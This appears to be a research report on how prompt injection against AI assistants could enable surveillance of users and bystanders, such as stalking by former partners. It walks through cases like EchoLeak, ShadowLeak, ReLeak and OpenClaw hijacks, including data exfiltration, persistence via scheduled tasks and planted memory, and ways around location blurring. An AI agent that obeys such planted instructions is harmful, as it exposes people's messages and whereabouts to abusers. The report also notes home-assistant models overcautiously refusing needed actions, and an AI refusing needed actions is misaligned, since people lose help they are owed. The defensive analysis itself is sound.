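Unlike email assistants, home assistants can also mistake ordinary speech for an instruction. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed staged scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. The scenes included people talking to each other, a television programme, and text on a screen that resembled a command. Each clip came with an action that a model could carry out or refuse, such as turning off a light or phoning a contact. Of the 17 scored clips, 14 called for no action and three required one.

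A model that received only the video acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 clips. When the researchers added an automatic transcript of the speech, this rose to four, which they attribute to errors in the transcripts. The models were also too cautious to be useful. None of those working alone carried out any of the three actions that were needed, and all of them missed a real fall.

The researchers used too few clips to estimate reliably how often a home assistant would make such mistakes, and they did not test a commercial product. Still, the experiment suggests that giving a model more to listen to can make it less safe. A bystander's words could also trigger an action without anyone intending an attack. For example, if a guest mentions calling someone, the assistant could, in principle, place a call that broadcasts the rest of the conversation.

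### Home cameras, doorbells and robots

Nassi and colleagues used Gemini's home agent to operate lights, windows and a boiler, but did not open a camera feed. If an assistant can also display a doorbell or indoor camera feed, planted text might lead it to do so. The watcher would then need a way to receive the pictures, so this route requires at least one more step than the Zoom attack.

*PromptShield Home* includes two still images for testing whether a model can tell an empty room from an occupied one. A hijacked assistant with camera access could use this ability to tell an attacker whether anyone is home, or whether a second person is in the bedroom, without sending any images. A one-word answer is much easier to send than a video and less likely to trigger a filter, and it might be enough for a burglar or a jealous ex-partner.

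Doorbells expose people with even less connection to the account holder, such as delivery workers and the neighbours across the street. A household robot could add a camera that moves from room to room. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers injection through the surroundings of robots that handle objects, but not surveillance. Surveillance by a hijacked household robot remains only plausible.

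### Smart glasses

Smart glasses with an assistant can read signs, describe a scene or help a visually impaired person find the way. To do this, their cameras must capture whatever is in front of the wearer, which usually includes other people. Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026) reports on a Cybernews study of seven brands, in which all of the apps tested processed their main AI features in the cloud. So even without an attacker, a bystander's image may go to a company's servers.

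Attackers can also plant instructions for AI glasses without sending the wearer anything, because the camera can pick up words on a poster or a sheet of paper. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models, using photos they took through AI glasses in more than 200 real places. They assumed that the attacker could put text in the scene but could not touch the glasses or know what the wearer would ask.

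The attacks' highest success rates were 96 per cent in simulated cases and 60 per cent in real-world ones. The planted text could make a model refuse to help, point to the wrong exit, or tell a visually impaired person that a staircase was flat ground. Some of it was in a language the wearer could not read, or in fluorescent writing that is hard for people to notice but visible to a camera. Li and colleagues also developed two defences, both of which reduced the success rate. One covers suspicious text before the image reaches the model, and the other checks for signs of it inside the model.

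In one of the paper's smart-glasses scenarios, a sign near a bystander can instruct the model to describe that person negatively. The wearer then gets an unfair account of someone who may never know about it. But none of the attacks made the glasses start recording or send pictures to an outsider.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in an earlier study, *Evil Vizier*. They attacked four systems that combine a language model with glasses, headsets or phones, including Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The attack on the Ray-Bans led to wrong or unsafe answers. A different attack, in which a model wrote malicious code for a virtual-reality application, could lead to data theft. *Evil Vizier* notes that the assistant in Meta's glasses can also issue commands to the device. If planted text could trigger a recording command, the glasses would become a surveillance tool, but neither study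 showed this.

A person who wants to misuse smart glasses can also try to change their software. *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code* (Arntz, 2026) reports that a researcher got around a protection meant to keep unauthorised software off Meta's glasses. The bypass was not easy, so the immediate risk to most people is probably small. But bystanders' protection often depends on the maker's software working as intended. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's glasses do not capture anything while their recording light is covered and can redact faces, but a modified device might lack both protections.

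Bystanders can also use injection for their own purposes, such as preventing cheating. *SEOYUN* (2026) describes exam documents designed to make AI glasses refuse to answer the wearer's questions. Li and colleagues treat the same technique as an attack.

### Screens and the dispute over Recall

A screenshot can reveal more than a photo of a room. It may show bank details, medical results and private messages, including those that were encrypted in transit. An assistant that operates apps may need to see the screen. OpenClaw can record a Mac's screen if the operating system has granted permission, and its *Node command policy* lists commands that can observe and operate an Android phone's screen once the owner enables them. The Chrome flaw allowed screenshots of almost any website open in the browser.

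Microsoft's Recall, introduced in May 2024 for a new range of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs, goes further because it keeps a history. It takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the snapshots in ordinary language, for example to find a recipe or a contract they saw earlier. TechRadar's *Windows Recall sounds like a privacy nightmare* cites Microsoft's figure that the default storage on a 256 GB device holds about three months of snapshots. A watcher would get the same three months, including snapshots taken before they became interested in the victim.

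Microsoft defended Recall by saying that the snapshots never left the computer. Users could also pause Recall, exclude particular apps and websites, and delete snapshots. But Xataka On's *Windows’ Photographic Memory Feature, Recall, Wants You to Trust Microsoft* quotes Microsoft's warning that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers.

Keeping data on the device protects it from some outsiders but not from someone who shares the device. Fortune (2024) pointed out that families often share computers and logins, and that Microsoft's Recall would save snapshots by default if the user clicked past its settings. It quoted security expert Eva Galperin: "I’ve got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works." Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Recall is a Privacy Disaster* (2024) collected similar reactions, including the description "spyware or stalkerware".

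OSnews reported that the first version of Recall kept text from its snapshots in an unencrypted database, and that Alexander Hagenah had written a tool to extract the contents. OSnews also suggested that an abusive partner might demand that Recall stay on at all times.

Microsoft responded in June 2024 by saying that Recall would be off by default, the database would be encrypted, and opening the history would require Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that accepts a face, fingerprint or PIN. It then delayed the release. Landymore's *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages* describes the eventual relaunch on Copilot+ PCs.

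These changes protect well against a thief who copies the database and fairly well against a curious relative who borrows the computer, but much less against a partner who knows the PIN or can force the victim to unlock the history. Making Recall optional doesn't help someone who isn't free to refuse it, and switching it off or deleting part of the history could provoke the abuser.

A hijacked assistant might expose Recall's screenshots to an attacker who has no access to the computer. If the assistant could search Recall while its user was signed in, the attacker could plant text telling it to find every mention of a new address or a lawyer's name. The attacker would not have to look through thousands of images, and storing them locally would not protect the user if the assistant could send out the results. This is plausible, but the known problems with Recall have involved people or software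 with access to the computer itself.

Recall can also capture what other people write to its user, and deleting a message may not delete the screenshot of it. A messaging app can protect these people by blocking Recall. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* reports that the encrypted messaging service Signal has done so. Signal's users therefore don't need to know whether the people they write to are running Recall, but users of other apps get this protection only if the developers also choose to block it.

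## Location: single readings, continuous sharing and inference

An assistant can get someone's location from their phone, or work out an address from their screen history, calendar, chats or photos. These methods range in accuracy from a few metres to a couple of hundred kilometres. Some give a single reading, while others build up a record of the person's movements.

### Four sources of location

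When someone opens a link on their phone, the server receives the connection's IP address, which the Gemini researchers used to estimate a phone's location. An attacker can look the address up in a database that assigns one location to each range of addresses. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four such databases against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. On fixed networks, such as home broadband, the median error was 3 to 16 km, depending on the database. On mobile networks it was 179 to 207 km, partly because phones in widely separated places may have addresses in the same range. An attacker can therefore usually locate a phone more precisely when it is on home Wi-Fi than when it is on mobile data. If the user has a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer, the lookup returns only the location of the VPN's server (MaxMind, *Geolocation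 accuracy*).

The phone's own location service is far more accurate because it combines satellite signals with nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*, collected about 20 hours of readings on four Android models. Median accuracy was about 4 to 10 m in most outdoor tests and 10 to 48 m indoors, with the worst results inside a 28-storey hotel in Las Vegas. The phones estimated these figures themselves, as the radius of a circle with a 68 per cent chance of containing the phone, so actual errors may differ. Even indoor readings are often accurate enough to narrow a search to one building or a few neighbouring ones.

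Continuous location sharing in a map or family app, such as Apple's Find My, lets chosen people see a person's position until someone turns it off. The position normally comes from the phone's location service, so the figures from Palathinkal and colleagues are a reasonable guide to its accuracy if the phone is online and the position is recent. Continuous sharing also shows when the person left work, which route they took and where they spent the night. If a hijacked assistant could open the app, it might also read the positions of everyone who shares with the account holder. This is plausible in the sense used above for cameras and microphones.

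The last source is inference from calendars, bookings, photos and messages, and its accuracy depends on the evidence. A hotel confirmation gives an exact address, a tagged photo may show where someone took it, and a complaint about the local trains may only suggest a region. Inference can also be wrong, for example when someone has booked a room for a relative. But unlike a location sensor, a calendar can show where a person will be at ten o'clock next Thursday.

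Assistants add to this material themselves. The Keyword reports that ChatGPT deletes a user's precise coordinates after each response but keeps the names of restaurants and venues from its answers in the chat history. With memory enabled, ChatGPT may also use a saved home city when it searches the web, according to OpenAI. OpenClaw can also read the location pins that other people send in chat apps, according to OpenClaw Playbook, an independent guide.

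### What the location permission leaves open

Refusing an assistant the location permission stops it from getting coordinates directly from the phone. The other sources remain available, as the table shows.

| Source | Typical accuracy | Does refusing the assistant's location permission stop it? | What would stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 3–16 km on fixed networks, 179–207 km on mobile (Nabi and colleagues) | No | A VPN, or limits on which links the assistant can open |
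| Phone's location service | 4–10 m outdoors, 10–48 m indoors (Palathinkal and colleagues) | Yes, for direct requests | The permission itself, or approximate location |
| Standing share | Probably similar to the phone's location service | No, because the map or family app has its own permission | Ending the share |
| Inference | From an exact address to a region | No | Disconnecting the assistant from mail, calendar, photos and chats |

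The company behind an assistant may also supply a location by default. Google (2026) lists three sources for Gemini: the general area from the device, the IP address, and any Home or Work address saved in the user's Google Account. Only the general area from the device depends on the phone's permission. Anthropic infers the country or region of Claude's users from their IP addresses, partly to prevent abuse, and doesn't let them turn this off. A saved home address is much more precise than a country, which is rarely sensitive.

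Settings with similar names can also cover different recipients. Apple's *Limit precise location from cellular networks* describes an option that may let a mobile network identify only a phone's neighbourhood, not its street address. The option doesn't change what friends and family see in Find My, so someone who turned it on to hide from a relative would still be sharing their exact position.

### The Grok leak of August 2026

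On 20 August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI reported in *Zero-click Grok data theft* that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok leak its user's data. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all their prompts in that conversation to a server chosen by the attacker. The user saw no warning and had no chance to refuse. Adversa AI also found no effective limit on where Grok could send the data.

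The firm sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws, but it demonstrated this one on the live product. Its headline refers to "chat histories", though the details describe only the current conversation. Even that could reveal a lot when combined with location. An approximate location might identify only a city, but if the person has just asked Grok about schools, solicitors and rented flats in one suburb, those questions could narrow it to that suburb.

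Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* adds that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to the outlet. Arntz (2026) reports in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that Adversa AI withheld the full details because xAI had not acted.

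xAI had received a similar warning in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an attack that leaked chat messages and the user's IP address. xAI closed the report, saying that the flaw had no practical impact. By then it had also started to include each user's name, handle and region in the standing instructions that Grok receives, so a successful attack could always obtain at least those. Grok did not have to call a location tool, because the region was already in its context.

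### How OpenClaw limits precision

OpenClaw has a tool that requests the location of a paired phone or computer. OpenClaw's *Location command* says the tool is off by default. On Android, the owner can choose "While Using", which works only when the OpenClaw app is open on the screen. Versions from outside Google's Play store also offer "Always", which allows readings in the background and displays a notice while it is active. An earlier edition of the document listed only "While Using" for Android.

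If location permission is set to "Always", a hijacked assistant could request the user's location every few minutes through the night, and a scheduled task could turn those requests into ongoing access.

OpenClaw's Android app has a separate switch for precise location. When a user turns it off, the app adds slowly changing random offsets to each position, then rounds the result to a 2 km grid. It leaves out altitude, speed and direction, and gives an uncertainty of at least 2,000 m. The app checks the switch again just before it replies, so turning precision off also limits requests that are already waiting. Positions the assistant has already received can't be withdrawn this way.

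OpenClaw's documentation also advises assistants to use the tool only when the user has enabled location and understands what that involves, but a hijacked assistant may ignore this advice. The precision switch is harder to bypass because the phone's software applies it before the model receives anything.

### Why fresh noise on every reading fails

Adding new random noise to each reading would be simpler than using a grid, but a watcher could remove most of the noise by averaging many readings taken at the same place. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 km both north–south and east–west, so that about two-thirds of readings fall within 2 km of the true position along each axis. A single reading hides a home quite well. Over many readings, though, the errors point north as often as south and largely cancel out. The typical error of the average along each axis is 2 km divided by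 the square root of the number of readings.

| Readings | Time needed at one reading a minute | Typical error in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2,000 m |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 200 m |
| 480 | One night of 8 hours | 91 m |
| 3,360 | Seven nights | 35 m |

The calculation assumes the phone stays in one place, as it usually does while its owner sleeps. After a week, the watcher would know the phone's position about as well as from one precise indoor reading.

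The GeoClue bug report *Adding random offsets to precise location doesn't reduce accuracy given repeated observations* describes a further weakness of noise with a fixed maximum. GeoClue is the location service that OpenClaw uses on Linux. If no error can exceed 3 km, a single reading places the phone within a band 6 km wide. A second reading 2 km farther north narrows the band to 4 km, and each new reading can narrow it further.

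Rounding to a grid avoids both problems. A phone that stays well inside one square reports the same position every time, so repeated readings reveal nothing more than the first. But when the reported position jumps from one square to the next, the watcher knows the phone was crossing the line between them at that moment, which may locate it much more closely than 2 km.

*LocationFudger.java*, the code that blurred locations in an older version of Android, deals with this by shifting the position before rounding it. The shift has a standard deviation of a quarter of the grid size, or 500 m on a 2 km grid. According to the code's comments, the shift changes slowly because apps could average out a new shift for every reading and might eventually work out one that never changed. OpenClaw describes the same combination of a grid and a drifting shift but doesn't give the size of its shifts.

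This makes the analysis much slower, but a watcher with months of readings could still estimate how close a home is to a grid line from how often the phone appears in the neighbouring square. With Android's figures, that would happen about 31 per cent of the time over the long run for a phone 250 m from the line, and about 2 per cent of the time for a phone 1 km away.

### What a 2 km square can still reveal

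An attacker can often infer what a place is from the time of a location reading. The map square where a phone spends most nights probably contains its owner's home, and the one where it spends weekdays probably contains a workplace or school.

How well a square hides someone depends on how many people live in it. A 2 km square covers 4 square kilometres, so it would hold 12,000 people at a density of 3,000 per square kilometre, but only 20 at a density of five. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) acknowledges this problem with Android's own 2 km grid. Android 17 replaces the grid with areas that are larger where fewer people live. OpenClaw's documentation still describes a fixed grid.

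Two squares together reveal more than either does alone. If one in 500 of those 12,000 residents works in a particular square across town, only 24 people match both squares.

These numbers matter to a stranger trying to identify a phone's owner. A former partner already knows whose phone it is, and may only want to know whether that person went to work, visited their mother or left town. Moving home by 40 km crosses about 20 squares, so a single night-time reading would show the move. An IP address from the new home's broadband would often show it too, but one from a mobile network might not, because the error can be around 200 km.

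### Other people at the same place

Tracking an account holder also reveals the location of anyone who lives or travels with them, even people without a phone. If a parent's phone stops at the same building at half past eight and half past three every weekday, a watcher can work out which school the children attend and when they will be outside it. A child's device can also expose an adult, as when family location sharing on a tablet shows one separated parent where the other now lives.

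Location data can expose a new partner who may never have had contact with the watcher. Repeated nights at an unfamiliar address suggest a relationship and show where the partner lives. The partner's name in a calendar could lead to the same address. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures.

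The consequences are most serious in a shelter for people escaping abuse, where many residents may depend on the address staying secret. One precise reading from one resident's phone could expose everyone in the building, including staff and children, and the shelter cannot easily move. Approximate location offers some protection in a city, where a 2 km square contains thousands of buildings, but less in a small town where only a few places could be a shelter.

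Android 17 will display an indicator when a non-system app uses location, and the owner can tap it to see which apps did so recently. That may help the person holding the phone, but the other residents can't see it or tell whether someone else's assistant has precise location turned on. A mother who leaves with two children can restrict every app on her own phone and still be found through a game console or tablet that the family set up years earlier to share its location.

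## Reading and forwarding messages, once or continuously

Even if someone's location is blurred to a 2 km square, an assistant that can search their messages could find the one where they gave a friend their new address in seconds. A hijacked assistant could also send that address to someone watching them.

### The three parts of a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data through an assistant: the assistant has access to private data, it processes untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally. If the assistant can't communicate externally, planted text can still mislead it, but the private data stays where it is.

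An ordinary messaging assistant has all three. People connect it to their messages so that it can read them. Anyone who knows their address or phone number can send it untrusted content, and it can send data out in a reply. Turning off replies may not be enough, because a web link or an image address can also carry data out, as in the Gemini experiments.

The first two parts are hard to separate because private messages and strangers' messages arrive in the same inbox, so companies tend to work on the third. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had caused to leak data since April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of these leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

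Willison is more sceptical of products that claim to detect attacks, and considers a 95 per cent detection rate a failing grade. At that rate, an attacker who sends 20 malicious messages has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming each message is an independent attempt. Similar messages would tend to fail together, but an attacker can change the wording, and someone obsessed with one person may have months to keep trying.

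### Work email: from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee an email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine material. Text in that email made Copilot put sensitive information into the address of an image, and the employee's app sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

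Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for images. The researchers got past all three with innocent-looking wording and gaps in how Microsoft's software handled links and approved sites. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and knew of no affected customers.

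*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" refers to the product, since there were no known victims, and Willison's list includes leaks from other commercial assistants up to two years earlier. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source or could extract only tightly limited data. The difference matters for surveillance because a watcher can't rely on the victim to open a strange document.

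Researchers have since found several more leaks in Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security firm Varonis, describes one that exposed emails, meeting details, files and sign-in codes after the victim clicked one link. The Next Web reports that the link was on a genuine microsoft.com address, so checking the address before clicking would not have helped. The sign-in codes are especially sensitive because an attacker who already had a victim's password might use one to enter another account.

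On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, and they too began with an email the victim didn't need to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed all three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no case of their use in a real attack.

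*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but the evidence supports the researchers here. Microsoft closed one image route in 2025, and the same team found another a year later.

### A leak that never touches the phone

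ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends five to thirty minutes gathering material for a report, and users can let it search their Gmail. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, researchers hid instructions in an email and asked the agent to research that day's messages. The agent took an employee's name and home address from a personnel email and sent them to the researchers' server without showing any sign of this on the screen.

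The agent had refused the researchers' earlier, more direct instructions, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. Radware reported the vulnerability on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

EchoLeak sent data out through the user's own app, where an employer's security software might have noticed it. ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers instead, so someone who examined the victim's phone would have found no spyware or suspicious traffic. Radware expects the same method to work with connected calendars, chats and shared files, but it has demonstrated it only with Gmail.

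### WhatsApp and the limits of encryption

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages. An assistant connected to one of the accounts can still read them, because it receives them after decryption.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) reports two experiments from April 2025 with a WhatsApp connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to assistants. In one experiment, the user had installed a second tool, which the attacker controlled. Instructions in the tool's description changed how the assistant sent WhatsApp messages, and the user's chat history went to the attacker.

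In the other experiment, the attacker only had to know the user's phone number and send them a WhatsApp message. This leaked less data, just the phone numbers of people the user had recently been in contact with.

The assistant asked the user to confirm before sending anything. The confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but the stolen data was outside the visible part of the text field. A user could read everything on the screen and approve the message without knowing it contained that data.

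Invariant Labs did not report a fix. The leak came from the combination of an assistant, a connector and a message, so perhaps no single company is responsible for it. Willison warns that vendors can't protect people who combine tools themselves.

### OpenClaw and a second line of command

OpenClaw's owner gives it orders through chat apps. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows that text planted in a document could make it accept orders from someone else too. While processing the document as part of an ordinary task, the assistant added a chat channel that the researchers controlled. They then told it to find files on the computer, send them out and delete the originals. The attack used only OpenClaw's intended features, so there was no software flaw to patch.

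With a chat channel, unlike a calendar invitation, an attacker can read one answer and then ask a follow-up question. The attacker could first ask "who has she been writing to?" and then ask about a particular name.

An attacker may also be able to access the owner's accounts without using the assistant. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes how an OpenClaw agent exposed to the internet can reveal the credentials for every service connected to it, because they are in its configuration files. The owner would then have to replace all those credentials, even after removing OpenClaw.

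### Marked web pages, unmarked contacts

When OpenClaw fetched a web page, it put markers around the text to tell the model that the content was untrusted. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* found that OpenClaw didn't add these markers to contacts and locations shared in chat apps, which it converted to plain text and placed directly in the prompt.

A contact's name and a location's label can contain any text, including instructions. Phones typically show only the beginning of a long name, so the user may not see the rest. The user still has to pass the contact or location to the assistant, for example by asking it to look up a contact's business.

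In Imperva's tests, the assistant then downloaded and ran a script from the researchers' server. The script only created an empty file, but a hostile one could have copied the owner's messages. The same kind of instruction failed when the researchers hid it in a picture, probably because models have had more training against that method. Imperva used a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted every attack in Mellafe Zuvic's test.

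OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.4.23 by moving names and labels into a separate channel for untrusted data. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants, and no common standard covers how assistants should pass chat items to a model. The mistake is easy to make because a contact looks like data, so it is less obvious than with a web page that a stranger may have written it.

Marking also does little against a message that makes a believable request. The Hacker News describes tests in which Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox full of invented business data. Although the agent had instructions to verify senders first, it forwarded mock passwords and access keys after receiving an email from an outside address, supposedly from a team leader dealing with an emergency. It also sent the details of 247 invented customers when it got a routine request for a customer list.

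Varonis recommends requiring approval before an assistant sends its first email to an unfamiliar address. This would have stopped both leaks if the person asked for approval had noticed the address. Like the calendar setting for known senders, it would do less against a former partner or a relative.

The table compares the main cases. The user action listed is the one in the researchers' demonstration.

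| Case | Product | What could leak | What the user did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration, April 2025 | Assistants with a WhatsApp connector | Chat history; contacts' phone numbers | Approved an apparently normal message | None reported |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files, Teams chats, the current conversation | Asked a routine question | May 2025 |
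| ShadowLeak, 2025 | ChatGPT Deep Research with Gmail | Personal details in emails | Asked for research on the inbox | August 2025 |
| Zenity, 2026 | OpenClaw | Files and anything else the assistant could reach | Had the assistant process a document | No specific flaw to patch |
| Imperva, 2026 | OpenClaw | Potentially anything on an unprotected computer | Passed on a contact or location | Version 2026.4.23 |
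| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Emails, sign-in codes, meetings, files | Clicked a link | Microsoft rated it critical in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive data | Clicked a link | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work emails, chats and files | Asked a routine question | September to November 2026 |

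Researchers carried out all of these attacks, but criminals have begun to try the method. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. This finding does not show that any of the emails led to successful surveillance.

### How a single leak becomes monitoring

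In most of these cases, the leak ends when the assistant finishes the task. An attacker who wants to see later messages has to repeat the attack or set up lasting access.

**Forwarding rules.** A forwarding rule sends a copy of incoming email to another address. The mail provider runs it without a language model, so later improvements to the assistant won't stop it. No assistant created such a rule in the cases above, but one that could operate a mailbox's settings page might. Gmail first sends a confirmation code to the receiving address. This protects strangers from unwanted email but not the account holder, because a watcher who owns that address receives the code.

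**Scheduled tasks.** The evening task that Yair planted in Gemini could read messages but needed a way to send them out. Zenity's researchers could do both with OpenClaw. Through their chat channel, they created a Windows task that ran every two minutes and altered the file that defines OpenClaw's identity and behaviour, so that the assistant would collect new instructions from their server. Their control survived a restart and the removal of the original chat channel. If the owner repaired only the file, the task would alter it again within two minutes.

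**Altered memory.** Varonis' *CoSnitch* found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot Personal's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. According to the United Nations University, these instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and device changes. The only reliable way to clear them was to review and reset Copilot's memory.

A planted memory can leak data only if the attacker also has a channel for getting the data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined a planted memory with such a channel. According to the technology site daily.dev, one compromise could expose emails and passwords from any later conversation. Microsoft has patched these flaws too, but closing the channel does not necessarily delete a memory planted earlier.

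Chat apps such as WhatsApp let users link a computer or second device to their account, and an assistant's connector may use this feature. Linking one normally requires a step on the owner's phone, so planted text alone is unlikely to do it. The risk is greater once a connector is set up. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a flaw in one WhatsApp connector that let other programs running under the same computer login send messages from the account and read the user's files. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw.

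These forms of access are in different places, so there is no single screen on which to check for them.

| Standing access | Where it is | Does it survive a password change? | Does it survive a new phone? | Where the account holder could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-forwarding rule | The mail provider's servers | Usually | Yes | Forwarding, filter or rule settings, often only on the full website |
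| Scheduled task in an online assistant | The assistant account | Usually | Yes | The assistant's list of scheduled tasks |
| Scheduled task on a computer | The computer's operating system | Yes | Yes | The computer's task scheduler |
| Altered memory in an online assistant | The assistant account | Yes, in CoSnitch | Yes, in CoSnitch | The assistant's memory settings |
| Altered identity file or added chat channel in OpenClaw | The computer running OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | OpenClaw's files and channel settings |
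| Linked device | The chat service and the linked device | Often, since some chat apps have no ordinary password | Depends on the app | The app's list of linked devices |

Changing the password, the usual advice after a break-in, may not end this kind of surveillance, because the attacker may never have had the password. The change may disconnect the assistant from the mailbox for a while, but a planted task or memory can start working again when the owner reconnects the assistant.

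### A group chat of twelve

Suppose 12 friends share a WhatsApp group and one of them, Ana, connects an assistant to her account. An attacker who knows Ana's number sends her a private message containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant can read whatever Ana can, including the group, so hijacking it could expose the other 11 people's names, phone numbers, messages and plans. If everyone writes equally often, 11 of every 12 messages in the group come from people who didn't give the assistant permission to read them.

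The other 11 group members have no setting that can disconnect Ana's assistant. A chat app may let them restrict its own AI features or stop members from exporting a conversation, but those settings don't control a separate program reading through Ana's account. If they leave the group, Ana keeps the messages they have already sent. Disappearing messages reduce how much history the assistant can read, but an assistant that reads the group every evening would still see messages set to vanish after 24 hours.

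The attacker could also be a member of the group. A former partner who remains in a group of mutual friends can already read what people write there, but one planted message could reach several members' assistants. Those assistants might have access to the friends' private conversations with the person the former partner is looking for. Blocking the former partner would not remove those conversations from the friends' accounts.

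The chance of this exposure rises quickly as more people connect assistants. If 5 per cent of people have connected one, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one of the other 11 members has. At 10 per cent the chance is 69 per cent, and at 25 per cent it is 96 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but friends and colleagues often adopt the same products. These are the chances that at least one assistant can read the group, and the chance that someone has hijacked such an assistant is lower.

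## How partners and stalkers already use phones, accounts and home devices

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of digital tools to control, monitor, harass or harm a person. Researchers call it intimate partner surveillance when someone uses these tools to monitor a current or former partner's location, communications or behaviour. Most research on such surveillance concerns ordinary phones, accounts and household products.

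### How common it is

The main national figures cover broader categories than intimate partner surveillance, such as all stalking by partners or all abuse that involves technology.

Two large US government surveys measure stalking. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 15,609 adults. It counts a person as a victim if the same partner used stalking tactics more than once and made them afraid or concerned for someone's safety. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022) contains results from a 2019 crime survey, which counts repeated unwanted behaviour that caused fear or substantial distress, or that would have frightened a reasonable person.

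*Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives figures from a representative sample of more than 4,500 adults. In Britain, the domestic abuse charity Refuge publishes the number of people referred to its specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Limits as a measure of surveillance by partners |
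|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Kudon and colleagues | US adults whose current or former partner had stalked them | Ever: 12.2% of women and 4.2% of men. Past year: 2.4% and 1.4% | Includes stalking without technology; 16.5% response rate; omits people without housing, some of whom may have fled a partner |
| U.S. Department of Justice | US residents aged 16 or over whom anyone had stalked in the past year | 1.3%, or 3.4 million people; 25% of them named a current or former partner | Includes stalking without technology; data from 2019 |
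| eSafety | Australian adults who had ever experienced technology-facilitated abuse | 51%, of whom 37% said it happened in a current or former relationship | Includes harassment and other abuse besides monitoring |
| Refuge | Referrals to one specialist team | 967 from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 542 the year before | Depends on who seeks help; 43% of the 967 reported economic abuse |

The two American surveys give very different rates of stalking by partners. One implies about 0.3 per cent of the population (a quarter of 1.3 per cent), while the past-year figures from Zhang Kudon and colleagues imply about 1.9 per cent, roughly six times as high. The surveys cover different years and use different questions, and people may be less likely to mention a partner's behaviour in a survey about crime. A percentage for stalking by partners is hard to interpret without knowing how the survey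 defined it.

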